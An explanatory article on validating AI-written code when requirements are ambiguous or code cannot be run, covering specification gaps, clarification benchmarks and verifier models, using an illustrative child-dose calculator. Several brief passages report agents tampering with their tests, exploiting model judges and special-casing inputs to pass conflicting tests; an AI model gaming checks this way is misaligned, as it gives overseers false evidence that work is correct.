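# The limits of AI code generation on ambiguous or untestable tasks, and how to validate model-written software before use

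## What running the code can and cannot show

AI code generation is the use of large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code, to write software from requests in ordinary language. The first such tools completed a line or a function while a programmer watched. By the end of 2026, coding agents do much of this work. A coding agent is a language model with access to a computer, where it can open and change files, run commands, and take a task from description to finished change without human intervention. Someone still has to decide whether the software is fit to use. This is easiest when a clear request comes with conclusive tests. It gets hard when the request leaves important things open, when nobody can run the code before it goes into service, or when nobody can say what the right output would be.

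### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a loop in which the model writes a program, runs it, and gets back an error message or a list of the tests that passed and failed. The model uses this output to revise the program and runs it again, until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on attempts. Information gained by running code and used to correct it is called execution-based feedback.

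*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of the loop, and an example from its prompts shows how it works. The program should count the zeros at the end of a factorial. The factorial of 9 is 362,880, so the correct answer is 1. A faulty translation from C++ into Python returns 1.8, because C++ drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers and Python's ordinary division keeps it. The feedback consists of the failed test and the actual result, which is enough to locate the fault, and the corrected program uses Python's whole-number division. The loop works here only because somebody knew the correct answer and put it in the test.

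With the models of that period (GPT-4 and older), the loop raised accuracy by up to 12 percent on two benchmarks that supplied tests. A third benchmark, of database queries, had no tests, so the model had to explain its own query and compare the explanation with the question. Accuracy there rose by 2 to 3 percent overall and by 9 percent on the hardest queries. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the smaller overall gain is consistent with the lack of expected answers to check against.

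Developers use the same signal to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how such tasks are built for the Qwen models from pull requests, which are changes to a code base submitted for review before merging. The pipeline separates an accepted change into the repair and its tests, then restores the code to its state before the repair. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model then gets the old code and a description of the problem, and its reward is either pass or fail.

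Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This helps explain why agents are stronger on tasks that a computer can check.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

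The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a human expert needs for a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that this measure doubles about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

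An agent may be unable to do some jobs that are as long as its time horizon, and retrying a failed job may not help. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks in METR's earlier suite are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. METR found that performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole.

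The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, Faisal recounts, models designed new evaluations for METR's own research, and the staff found none good enough to use. The best model was "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Because there are few judgment tasks and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, the evidence that models fall short is stronger than the evidence for how far.

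Company data show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. The author and investor Ramez Naam calculated time horizons for real tasks from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that, at 80 percent success, Naam's figures were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code as well as on whether anyone can check the answer, and Naam's comparison does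 not separate these causes of the gap.

### What it means for a program to be right

For example, a hospital might ask an agent for a function that calculates a child's dose of a medicine, and give the rule as "15 mg per kg, at most 1 g". (The numbers are illustrative, not clinical advice.) A 20 kg child gets 20 × 15 = 300 mg. The dose reaches the cap of 1 g, or 1,000 mg, at about 66.7 kg (1,000 ÷ 15) and stays there for heavier children.

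The requirement is what people need the software to achieve in the world, which here is that each child receives a dose that treats the illness and does no harm. The specification is the written statement of what the program must do, in this case a single line. The program is the code the agent produces. There are also assumptions about the program's environment, including that the number a nurse types in is the child's current weight in kilograms and that whoever prepares the medicine reads the result as milligrams.

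A test pairs an input with an oracle, which is the means of judging whether the output is correct. The oracle can be an expected value (such as 300 for the input 20), a rule that every output must obey, or a person who looks at the result.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tie these notions together with a condition that they take from the software researchers Zave and Jackson. Write R for the requirement, S for the specification, W for the assumptions about the environment and P for the program. Development has succeeded when

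S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S.

People get what they need if the program satisfies the specification, the specification and the assumptions together imply the requirement, and the assumptions are true where the program runs.

That argument can fail at any of its three links. The specification may capture the requirement badly, the program may violate the specification, or the assumptions may be false in production. A fourth weakness comes from the way people check the second link. They observe only that the program passes some set of tests, usually tests the agent could see while it worked, and many programs can pass those tests without satisfying the specification. Sion and April name the four gaps as follows (the dose examples are added here).

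| Gap | Lies between | How it could open in the dose function | What Sion and April set against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | requirement and specification | Children with weak kidneys need less, and the rule omits them | A person approves what the program must demonstrate |
| Conformance | specification and program | The code leaves out the cap | Tests and other verification |
| Evaluation | visible tests and specification | No visible test uses a weight above 66.7 kg | Tests that the agent never sees |
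| Model | assumptions and production | The scale sends pounds, so a 20 kg child counts as 44 and gets 660 mg | Evidence from the running system changes the assumptions |

Sion and April conclude that verification against the specification can close only the conformance gap. A finite set of tests narrows that gap, but closing it for every input takes an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof, which they would reserve for critical guarantees in code that lends itself to one. To address the evaluation gap, someone derives further tests from the same specification and withholds them from the agent. More tests of either kind do not narrow the requirement and model gaps. For example, a dose function can give the specified output for every weight from a newborn's to an adult's and still harm a child whose weight was supplied in pounds instead of kilograms.

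Sion and April also measured the evaluation gap, which is the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass the hidden ones. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs passed both sets of tests. In a pilot on 20 short functions, one program failed the hidden tests, and those tests required behaviour that the task description had not specified. The services were small, and the paper cites other work in which agents on larger systems passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones. For a small program with a careful specification, though, a strong agent will probably follow the specification correctly. The main risk is then a mistake in the specification or the assumptions, which running the code is least likely to reveal.

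### Why passing tests is weaker evidence than it looks

A test suite checks only a sample of the possible inputs. Suppose the dose function comes with tests for 10, 20 and 40 kg, which expect 150, 300 and 600 mg. A program that multiplies the weight by 15 and ignores the cap passes all three, but returns 1,200 mg for an 80 kg adolescent. Because this function takes a single number, a tester can close the gap by trying every weight in steps of 100 grams. Most software can't be tested this way because it responds to sequences of actions, and there are too many possible sequences to test.

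No general procedure could replace the sample either. The Qwen Team point to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. It is still possible to prove such properties for particular programs.

A test suite is also a measurable stand-in for what someone wanted. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading can end up in both. The agent might take "at most 1 g" to mean that the function should return an error for any child above 66.7 kg, and write a test that expects an error at 80 kg. The code then passes every test, but heavier children get no dose. Sion and April make the general point that consistency between two artefacts is not evidence of correctness when both come from the same interpretation.

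Tests written by human programmers can also be defective. When the Qwen Team examined tasks drawn from real pull requests, they found instructions that referred to private Slack discussions, tests for functions unrelated to the stated task, and tests that required a typo in the output because the original code had contained one. Such tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code. Defective tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. Repeated failure may therefore mean that the test is wrong, in which case an agent told to keep going until everything passes will change correct code to fit it.

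The Qwen Team judge any checking signal by three measures. Scalability is whether one can produce the signal cheaply in the quantity that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether its judgments hold up across varied and hostile inputs, and under pressure from a model that is learning to satisfy it. Most existing methods, they argue, have two of these and lack the third:

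- Tests are cheap and fairly robust, but they cover only a thin layer of intent.
- Language models that act as judges are cheap and can take in more of the intent, but a stronger model learns to exploit them.
- Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

This is a rough classification, not a measurement. The same paper documents agents that tampered with their tests, a form of reward hacking (satisfying the measure without doing the intended task), so "fairly robust" is about the strongest description justified. The trade-off is also different for someone approving a single program. Training requires judging enormous numbers of attempts, too many for experts to review. But a hospital with a single dose function can have a pharmacist spend an hour reviewing it, and the pharmacist may notice that the rule omits kidney function, which no test derived from the rule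 would reveal.

### Four questions that sort a task

How much a passing run is worth depends on the task, and four questions settle most of it.

1. Is the requirement settled? If the people concerned have not decided what they want, tests can only confirm somebody's guess.
2. Can the code run before use? A script that alters a live database or drives a machine may have no safe place for a trial. The loop then has nothing to work with, and the evidence must come from reading the code, from proof or from a simulation whose own assumptions need checking.
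3. Is the right output known? A program that forecasts or simulates may run without an error and return a number that nobody can compare with a true value.
4. Is a person's taste the standard? For the look of a web page, tests can establish that a button works, and people have to say whether the page is any good.

The answers can differ within one piece of software. A booking system may have settled rules for payment, an untried connection to a bank and a screen that its users dislike, and each part needs a different check. The dose function is among the most favourable cases. It runs in a fraction of a second on any computer, its expected output can be worked out by arithmetic, and judging it doesn't depend on taste. Only the first question is difficult, because one line of text has to convey everything the ward needs.

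## Settling what the software should do

The hospital's rule for the dose function, "15 mg per kg, at most 1 g", leaves the implementer at least four things to decide: what unit the weight is in, how to round the result, what to do when the weight is missing, and whether the cap applies to one dose or to a whole day. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that affect the result. A coding agent often makes these choices without mentioning them and still delivers a program that runs.

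### Several programs that all run

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define ambiguity by its effect on output. Write F_I(x) for what the program should return for input x under interpretation I. A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, and at least one input x for which

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

One of their examples is an instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program that keeps one copy of each number returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A program that removes every number that appears more than once returns 1, 3, 5, and neither program produces an error.

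The dose rule is ambiguous in this sense four times over.

| Open point | Input | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of weight | 44, from a scale that shows pounds | Treat as kilograms: 660 mg | Convert to kilograms: about 300 mg |
| Rounding | 13.7 kg | No rounding: 205.5 mg | Down to a multiple of 10: 200 mg |
| Missing weight | A blank field | Refuse to give a dose | Count the blank as zero: 0 mg |
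| Cap | 20 kg, four doses a day | 1 g per dose: 300 mg each | 1 g per day: 250 mg each |

The unit is the most dangerous of the four. The child gets more than double the right dose, and the cap doesn't catch the error because 660 mg is below 1 g. A check for implausible weights would also miss it unless the check used the child's age, because 44 kg is normal for a young teenager. With the same error, every child above about 30 kg (66.7 lb) gets the full 1 g.

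A 20 kg child given four doses a day would get 1,200 mg in total, so if the cap is a daily limit, each dose would have to be smaller. The function would then need the number of doses as a second input, which the request does not include.

Suppose there are two readings of the unit, three rounding rules (none, to the nearest 10 mg, down to a multiple of 10 mg), three responses to a missing weight (refuse, count it as zero, estimate it from age) and two readings of the cap. That makes 36 different programs. The earlier tests, which expect 150, 300 and 600 mg at 10, 20 and 40 kg, reject 27 of them, but only because their author had already settled on kilograms and a cap per dose. The other nine pass. More runs would show what each of the nine does with 13.7 kg or a blank field, but somebody has to ask the ward and the pharmacy which one the hospital wants.

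### Unclear requests and the code they produce

A request can also contradict itself. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) compared contradictory requests with ambiguous and incomplete ones. They had GPT-4 introduce one of these three defects into each description in two standard sets of small Python problems, and five reviewers checked the altered descriptions. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 then wrote programs from the original and altered descriptions.

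On one of the sets, HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8 percent of the problems from the original descriptions. It solved 45.1 percent from the incomplete ones, 34.8 percent from the ambiguous ones and 6.7 percent from the contradictory ones. Yet 95 percent of its programs for the contradictory descriptions ran without an error, compared with 98 percent for the originals, so an agent that checks only for crashes would have detected little difference.

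Larbi and colleagues got the 6.7 percent by scoring every program with the original tests, which reflect the description before the rewrite. No program can satisfy both halves of a contradiction, and a model failed if it followed the half that disagreed with the original description. The best response would have been to point out the conflict, but the score gave no credit for that. Suppose the hospital's document contains the dose rule and also a worked example from an old leaflet, in which a 30 kg child gets 400 mg instead of the 450 mg the rule gives. An agent that must satisfy both can pass every test by adding a special case for exactly 30 kg.

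Yang and colleagues gave models released between 2023 and early 2025 both clear requests and ambiguous rewrites of them, and asked whether each was ambiguous. The models were poor at telling the two apart. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the ambiguous requests, but about half of the requests it flagged were clear, which is no better than chance. The other models had similar precision. Simply asking a model whether a request is clear was therefore of little use, at least with these models.

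Misunderstanding is common in daily work as well. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had a model label 535,737 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. Excluding opening messages, 20 percent of the users' replies were negative. Misunderstood requests accounted for 21.1 percent of the negative feedback, and errors in carrying out the work for 56.6 percent. These users could read code and were well placed to notice when the assistant misread a request. A ward nurse who sees only a number in milligrams might not complain, so the share of complaints is a poor guide to how many misreadings go unnoticed.

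### Ways to find the open points

Differences between programs written for the same request can reveal what the request leaves open. In ClarifyGPT, a system that Mu and colleagues published in 2024, a model writes several programs for a request, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs agree, the system treats the request as clear. If they differ, the model compares the programs, writes questions about the differences and adds the user's answers to the request before it writes the final version. With the dose function, three of five programs might refuse a blank weight while two return 0 mg. The model could then ask what the function should do when nobody has weighed the child.

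Yang and colleagues tested this signal by having each model write five programs per request and counting the pairs that differed on at least one test. For GPT-4, 14 percent of pairs differed on clear HumanEval requests and 28 percent on ambiguous ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 7 and 17 percent. Disagreement is a reason to look more closely at the request, though some of it comes from ordinary mistakes. Agreement is even weaker evidence, because five programs that all assume kilograms will agree even if the request never specified a unit. Comparing programs from several different models, or from prompts that call for an unusual reading, may expose more assumptions, but not those that every model shares.

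A user may find it easier to judge a concrete case than to answer an abstract question. Nandan and Kumar (2025), in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, built a system on this idea:

1. A model writes a first program from the request.
2. The model proposes inputs on which the request might be ambiguous, and a separate tool analyses the program's code to add edge cases.
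3. The system runs the program on these inputs and shows the user each input with its output.
4. The user accepts an output or types in the right one.
5. The model rewrites the program to fit the corrections.

In one task, the program had to find the position of the smallest digit in a piece of text. The request did not cover text without digits, and the first program usually returned −1. A user who wanted the length of the text instead would correct the output for "abcde" to 5, and the model had to infer the general rule from that correction.

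TiCoder, which grew out of work by Lahiri and colleagues in 2022, also confirms intent through proposed tests, but according to Nandan and Kumar, the user only says whether each output is right. This is less work for the user but provides less information. If a proposed test gives a 0 mg dose for a blank field, a user who answers "no" rules out one program but doesn't indicate whether the ward wants an error message or an estimate.

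Nandan and Kumar tried their system on six beginners' tasks with an open model from 2024. The inputs it proposed separated the intended reading from at least 94 percent of the wrong ones, but the final programs did not always follow the intended reading. On the digit-position task, all 100 runs gave the intended program, whichever of four readings the researchers had chosen. On a task to count the digits in a number, where the user wanted each different digit counted once, all 25 runs still counted every digit. On a third task, "find the first vowel", the user wanted the vowel that came first alphabetically. None of the 100 runs produced that program, and 95 returned the vowel that came first in the text.

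The last two failures call for different remedies. In the digit-counting task, the user's corrections were already saved as tests, and the wrong program failed them. The experiment allowed only one rewrite, but a normal agent would see the failures and try again. In the vowel task, only 12 percent of runs produced an input on which the two readings differed, so in most runs the wrong program passed everything the user had approved. To catch the error in those runs, the user would have needed to think of a word such as "orange", where o is the first vowel in the word but a is the first in the alphabet.

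### Training a model to ask better questions

People have limited patience for questions, and some questions matter far more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, solely to ask clarifying questions. They removed information, by category, from the reports in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A coding agent's success rate on 700 such cases fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Missing error information, such as a crash message, had the strongest link to failure, followed by missing detail about how to make the repair. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is only indicative.

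The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each set of questions:

r = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance).

Non-redundancy penalises questions the report already answers. Diversity penalises repeated questions and stock questions that would fit any report. Answerability is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full report, as a stand-in for what a user could know. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information that mattered most in the first experiment. A set of questions that fails an early stage gets no reward, which stops the model from earning reward for easy but useless questions.

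The coding agent solved 22.4 percent of 250 incomplete reports without asking anything, and 41.6 percent when given the full reports. With CLARITI's questions it solved 36.8 percent, and with GPT-5's it solved 35.6 percent, a difference of three reports. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, success dropped to 24.4 percent, so questions that users can't answer barely helped.

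One user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI generated a request for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing, which few users would know. On the ward, "Does the scale show kg or lb?" is likewise a better question than one about the units in an upstream data feed.

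### Whether models ask at all

None of these methods helps if the agent goes straight to code. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 419 contest problems and deleted one to three necessary details from each. Each missing detail had a matching question and answer. The six models tested, from 2024 and 2025, could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, or write the program.

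The tasks called for an average of 1.65 questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were irrelevant. Incomplete descriptions lowered every model's success rate by 7.8 to 19.8 percentage points. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8 percent of tasks. Extra reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on complete problems from 48.8 to 50.0 percent but lowered it on incomplete ones from 38.2 to 34.3 percent. Fang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning strengthens a guess the model has already made.

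Missing units were among the easier gaps. Three of the five models in that comparison asked about them in two thirds of cases, which would still leave a third of the questions about pounds or kilograms unasked. Few of the gaps involved units, so the two-thirds figure is only a rough estimate. No model asked about missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, in more than 12.5 percent of cases.

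Models do better when the set-up calls for questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) put eleven coding agents and models in conversation with a scripted user and scored their questions. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing technical conditions, taking an average of about 1.5 turns for each. The models and tasks differ from those in ClarifyCodeBench, but the contrast suggests that models can often find the right question and tend not to ask it when they are free to write code instead. Telling a model to ask questions before it writes code is an easy precaution.

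### SWE-Clar: a test on paid commissions

A client's request for a booking system is very different from a contest problem with a sentence removed. In *SWE-CLAR* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for Upwork, turned 100 real software jobs from that freelance platform into a benchmark. Each job had paid at least $4,000 and had a record of the conversation between client and freelancer. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from these records, and two reviewers checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent with one another. The researchers left out design work that they could not assess with tests and replaced clients' accounts and data with local substitutes.

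The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of materials, and it can question a client simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna. The client has the complete requirements but answers only what each question asks, and another instance of Luna reviews every reply before the agent sees it. When the agent decides it has enough information, the conversation ends and two separate runs begin from that point. In the first, the agent writes the software without further contact with the client, and it succeeds only if every acceptance test passes. In the second, the agent answers questions about the requirements, and a judge model gives each answer full, half or no credit. The benchmark has 512 of these questions. They are kept out of the first run because they could hint at requirements the agent had missed.

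| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Score on requirement questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 |

With 100 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so the ranking of models with similar rates is uncertain. The all-or-nothing rule is also strict. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5 percent of the individual requirements but failed every task in which it missed even one. A client would probably also consider the software a failure if the missed requirement involved payments.

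Li and colleagues then varied how much information two of the models had about the requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 percent of the tasks with no client contact, 49 percent after asking questions, and 75 percent with the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5, 39 and 71 percent under the same conditions. The 26-point gap between Luna's last two scores came from requirements it had failed to obtain or understand. Luna failed the remaining 25 percent of tasks even with the complete requirements.

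The 6 percent probably makes guessing look worse than it would be in practice. The acceptance tests depend on agreed details, such as how to start the program and what format its output takes, and some of those were available only from the client. A human client could accept a different output format. The gap between 49 and 75 percent is more informative because the agent was free to ask. Luna with complete requirements also passed more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did by asking, although Luna cost about a fiftieth as much per task in the main comparison. Someone with a fixed budget may gain more from better requirements than from a better model.

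By the end of a typical conversation, the agents had obtained a full statement of only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the opening request. They could work out some of the others from the materials. ClarEval's 95 percent came from much smaller tasks, with far less to find out.

Even when the client had stated a requirement completely, the models sometimes misunderstood it. They later misstated 2.8 to 6.4 percent of these requirements and described another 2.4 to 14.9 percent incompletely. GPT-6 Astra misstated 3.2 percent, about eight of 249. In software for a hospital ward, a similar error would be to describe a daily limit after the client had said "the cap is per dose."

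A model can also state the rule correctly and then break it in the code. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its program first converted whatever it received into a list, so an invalid empty record became a valid empty list and the program reported no error. For each model, between 6.1 and 7.8 percent of all requirements had a correct answer but failing code.

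Even so, the answers helped predict where the code would fail. Code passed the relevant tests for 86 to 91 percent of the requirements that a model had explained correctly, but for only 34 to 68 percent of those it had explained wrongly. Asking a model a few questions about the requirements before any code exists can show which ones need closer checking.

Of two other benchmarks from 2026, Ambig-SWE removes information from SWE-bench Verified reports and lets the agent question a simulated reporter, while HiL-Bench tests whether agents can identify when they need a person's help. Li and colleagues note that both, like ClarifyCodeBench, mainly measure whether an agent obtains the missing information. The misstated requirements in SWE-Clar are a reason to check understanding as well.

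### When to ask and when to assume

Every question takes somebody's time, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell. If an agent asks about everything, people also learn to click through its questions, and they may then answer the one about pounds with the same careless "yes" as the one about the font.

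A sensible rule is to ask about a requirement when a wrong guess would be harmful or hard to notice, and to assume an answer when a wrong guess would be obvious and easy to correct. In a dose calculator, for example, it's fine to guess the width of the weight field, because a nurse will see at once if it's too narrow, but the unit needs to be confirmed, because a mistake there could produce a wrong dose that nobody notices.

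The timing of questions also matters. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues let the two cheapest models keep asking questions while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. Both also scored lower on the requirement questions. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up old assumptions with new answers. Stronger models may cope better, but for now these results are a good reason to finish a round of questions before coding starts.

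Real clients are harder to question than simulated ones. The simulated client in SWE-Clar has complete information, replies at once and keeps its requirements fixed. Even so, a reviewing model sent back 561 of its 4,418 draft replies. About 300 of those 561 were wrong at first, and a busy ward has no such reviewer. The simulation is harder in one respect, because it gives only the information the agent asks for, while a helpful pharmacist might mention kidney function unprompted. On balance, the benchmark probably overstates how well questioning works, because it leaves out the hardest case, a person who doesn't yet know the answer.

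The Qwen Team observe that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. The Upwork records fit this observation. On average, 69 percent of the requirements that emerged after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, some perhaps after the client had seen early work, though the records don't establish that.

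This seems to conflict with the advice to finish asking before coding. One way to reconcile them is to work in rounds. The team shows the client a rough version or a page of example inputs and outputs, revises the written specification based on the client's reactions, and has the agent start again from the new specification. The client gets something to react to, and the agent doesn't have to sort current decisions from abandoned ones in a long conversation. No experiment here tests that arrangement directly, but restarting takes little work for a small program.

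### A procedure

For the dose function, the whole process might take an hour.

1. **List the open points.** Go through the units, limits, rounding, missing and extreme values, and any examples that conflict with the rules. Have one or more models write several programs and compare their outputs. Keep a point on the list if someone can name an input on which two readings give different results.

2. **Ask the people who know.** The nurses know what the scale displays, and the pharmacist knows what the cap means. Put each question as a case: "A 20 kg child gets four doses a day. Should each be 300 mg or 250 mg?" Leave out anything that the person has no way of knowing.

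3. **Record the answers and the remaining assumptions.** Each entry needs an example and the name of whoever decided it. The ward's record might read: weight in kilograms; round down to a multiple of 10 mg, so 13.7 kg gives 200 mg; no dose and a clear message if the weight is blank; a cap of 1 g per dose. Under assumptions, it might say that every scale on the ward shows kilograms. The examples can later serve as tests. Tests that demand behaviour missing from the record are unfair to the agent, a fault that some benchmarks share.

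4. **Check what the agent has understood.** Give the record to the agent in a fresh session and have it answer specific questions before it writes any code. "What happens at 80 kg?" should get the answer 1,000 mg. If the answer is wrong, the record may be unclear, and rewording it is cheaper than repairing the program.

5. **Obtain approval.** The pharmacist and a senior nurse approve the record, assumptions included, and approve it again whenever it changes. The approved record also supplies the starting point for the list of what the team must demonstrate before release.

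Someone needs to visit the ward and check the assumption about the scales before anyone signs. If one scale shows pounds, the team can have it reset or add a unit field that the nurse must fill in.

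## Checking code that cannot be run or whose right output is unknown

Suppose that on the visit to the ward, the team finds a scale that has shown pounds for the past year. They reset the scale, but the hospital's database still holds several thousand weights in the wrong unit, so an agent writes a script to convert them. The script will run once, on live patient records. If it also converts weights that were already in kilograms, a 20 kg child will be recorded as weighing 9 kg, and the child's next dose will fall from 300 mg to 130 mg.

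The hospital also wants to know whether the wrong doses kept children in hospital longer. An agent writes a program that analyses the records and returns an average of 0.4 extra days. Anyone can run the program, but nobody knows the true figure, so there is no oracle to test the result against. The analysis therefore needs different checks from the conversion script, which has no safe place to run.

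### Compilers, simulators and trial copies

Like the conversion script, plenty of other software is hard to test by running it. A controller may be meant for a pump in a working plant, and a device may not exist yet when its software is due. A change to live network settings can cut the connection needed to undo it. An old payroll system may depend on a component that nobody can find.

A compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Static analysis tools search the code for suspicious patterns, such as a variable that has no value when the program first reads it. Both can examine paths that a trial run might never reach. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models. It did not cover wrong outputs, which compilers rarely catch. A script that converts the same weight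 twice still compiles, because both multiplications are valid arithmetic. Giving pounds and kilograms separate data types lets the compiler catch some unit mistakes, but the database holds plain numbers, so the script must still assign each weight the right type.

A simulator imitates the machine in software. A hardware test rig connects the actual controller to simulated sensors and motors, which also exposes problems with timing and memory. Both cover only the conditions their builders thought to include. If the simulated valve closes instantly and the real one takes two seconds, a controller that starts the pump too early can pass every trial. Engineers can replay logged commands from the plant through the simulator and compare its response with the logged one to get some idea of how far to trust it. Sion and April recommend that a verification report list what the test environment leaves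 out. In their example, there is no evidence about how a payment service handles simultaneous retries on several copies of itself, because the test environment does not model them.

For a data migration, the best rehearsal is usually a full run on a copy of the database. If the script corrects patient weights from a faulty scale, the team can count those weights and check that exactly those changed. Running the script on the copy a second time should change nothing. A rehearsal on a copy can still miss problems that arise on the live system, where a nurse may enter a weight halfway through the run or a saved change may trigger a message to the pharmacy. Some scripts have a "dry run" option that lists the planned changes without making them. This is safe to use on live records, but it skips the code that writes the changes, so it can't show what happens if the script stops halfway. The team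 also needs a backup that someone has already tried restoring.

It often helps to shrink the part of the code that cannot be tried before use. The rule that decides which weights to convert can be a separate function that takes a record and returns a weight, and an agent can test that function with ordinary tests. Only the few lines that write to the database then have to be checked by rehearsal and reading. Engineers can split a controller the same way, putting the decision to open a valve in one function and the code that sends the electrical signal in another.

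### Models that judge code by reading it

An execution-free verifier is a model that scores code by reading it rather than running it. Such verifiers usually learn from code that has been run. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Sifting through the Chaff*, trained one on programs together with their results and error messages. The model learned to classify each program as correct or faulty and to predict the error message or wrong output. When it ranked new programs for a set of contest problems, its first choice was correct 31 percent more often, in relative terms, than that of an earlier ranker trained on labels alone.

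Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, applied the approach to coding agents. Their verifier reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a reported problem and answers YES or NO. The training labels came from tests: an attempt counted as a YES if its change passed the tests for that problem. If p_YES and p_NO are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, the score is

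r = p_YES / (p_YES + p_NO),

which lies between 0 and 1.

The usual way to evaluate a verifier is to have it pick the best of several attempts and count how often the pick is right. Two of the researchers' early verifiers did about equally well on this measure, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when the researchers used the verifiers' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

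Two further measures explained the difference. The first, AUC, measures classification accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two verifiers' AUCs differed by 0.095. The second, calibration, is how well scores match actual frequencies. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. The better verifier's calibration error was about a third of the other's.

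Both measures matter to someone with a single conversion script. Ranking doesn't help when there is only one candidate, and the best of several candidates may still be wrong. The hospital needs to know how often a script with this score is faulty.

The finished SWE-RM, used to pick from 32 attempts, raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0 to 74.6 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Max and from 51.6 to 62.0 percent for the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash. On the larger model's attempts, its calibration error was 0.047, so its scores were off by about five percentage points on average. Its AUC was 0.768, so when a correct and an incorrect attempt were paired at random, the incorrect one scored higher nearly a quarter of the time. This is accurate enough to help choose among attempts, but not to approve a script for patient records.

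The method may also transfer poorly to code that nobody can run. When trained on 500 examples, the verifier had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times its error when trained on 100,000. Few organisations have thousands of labelled attempts at plant-control code. SWE-RM's input also normally includes the output of commands that the agent ran, which would be missing for code that cannot be run.

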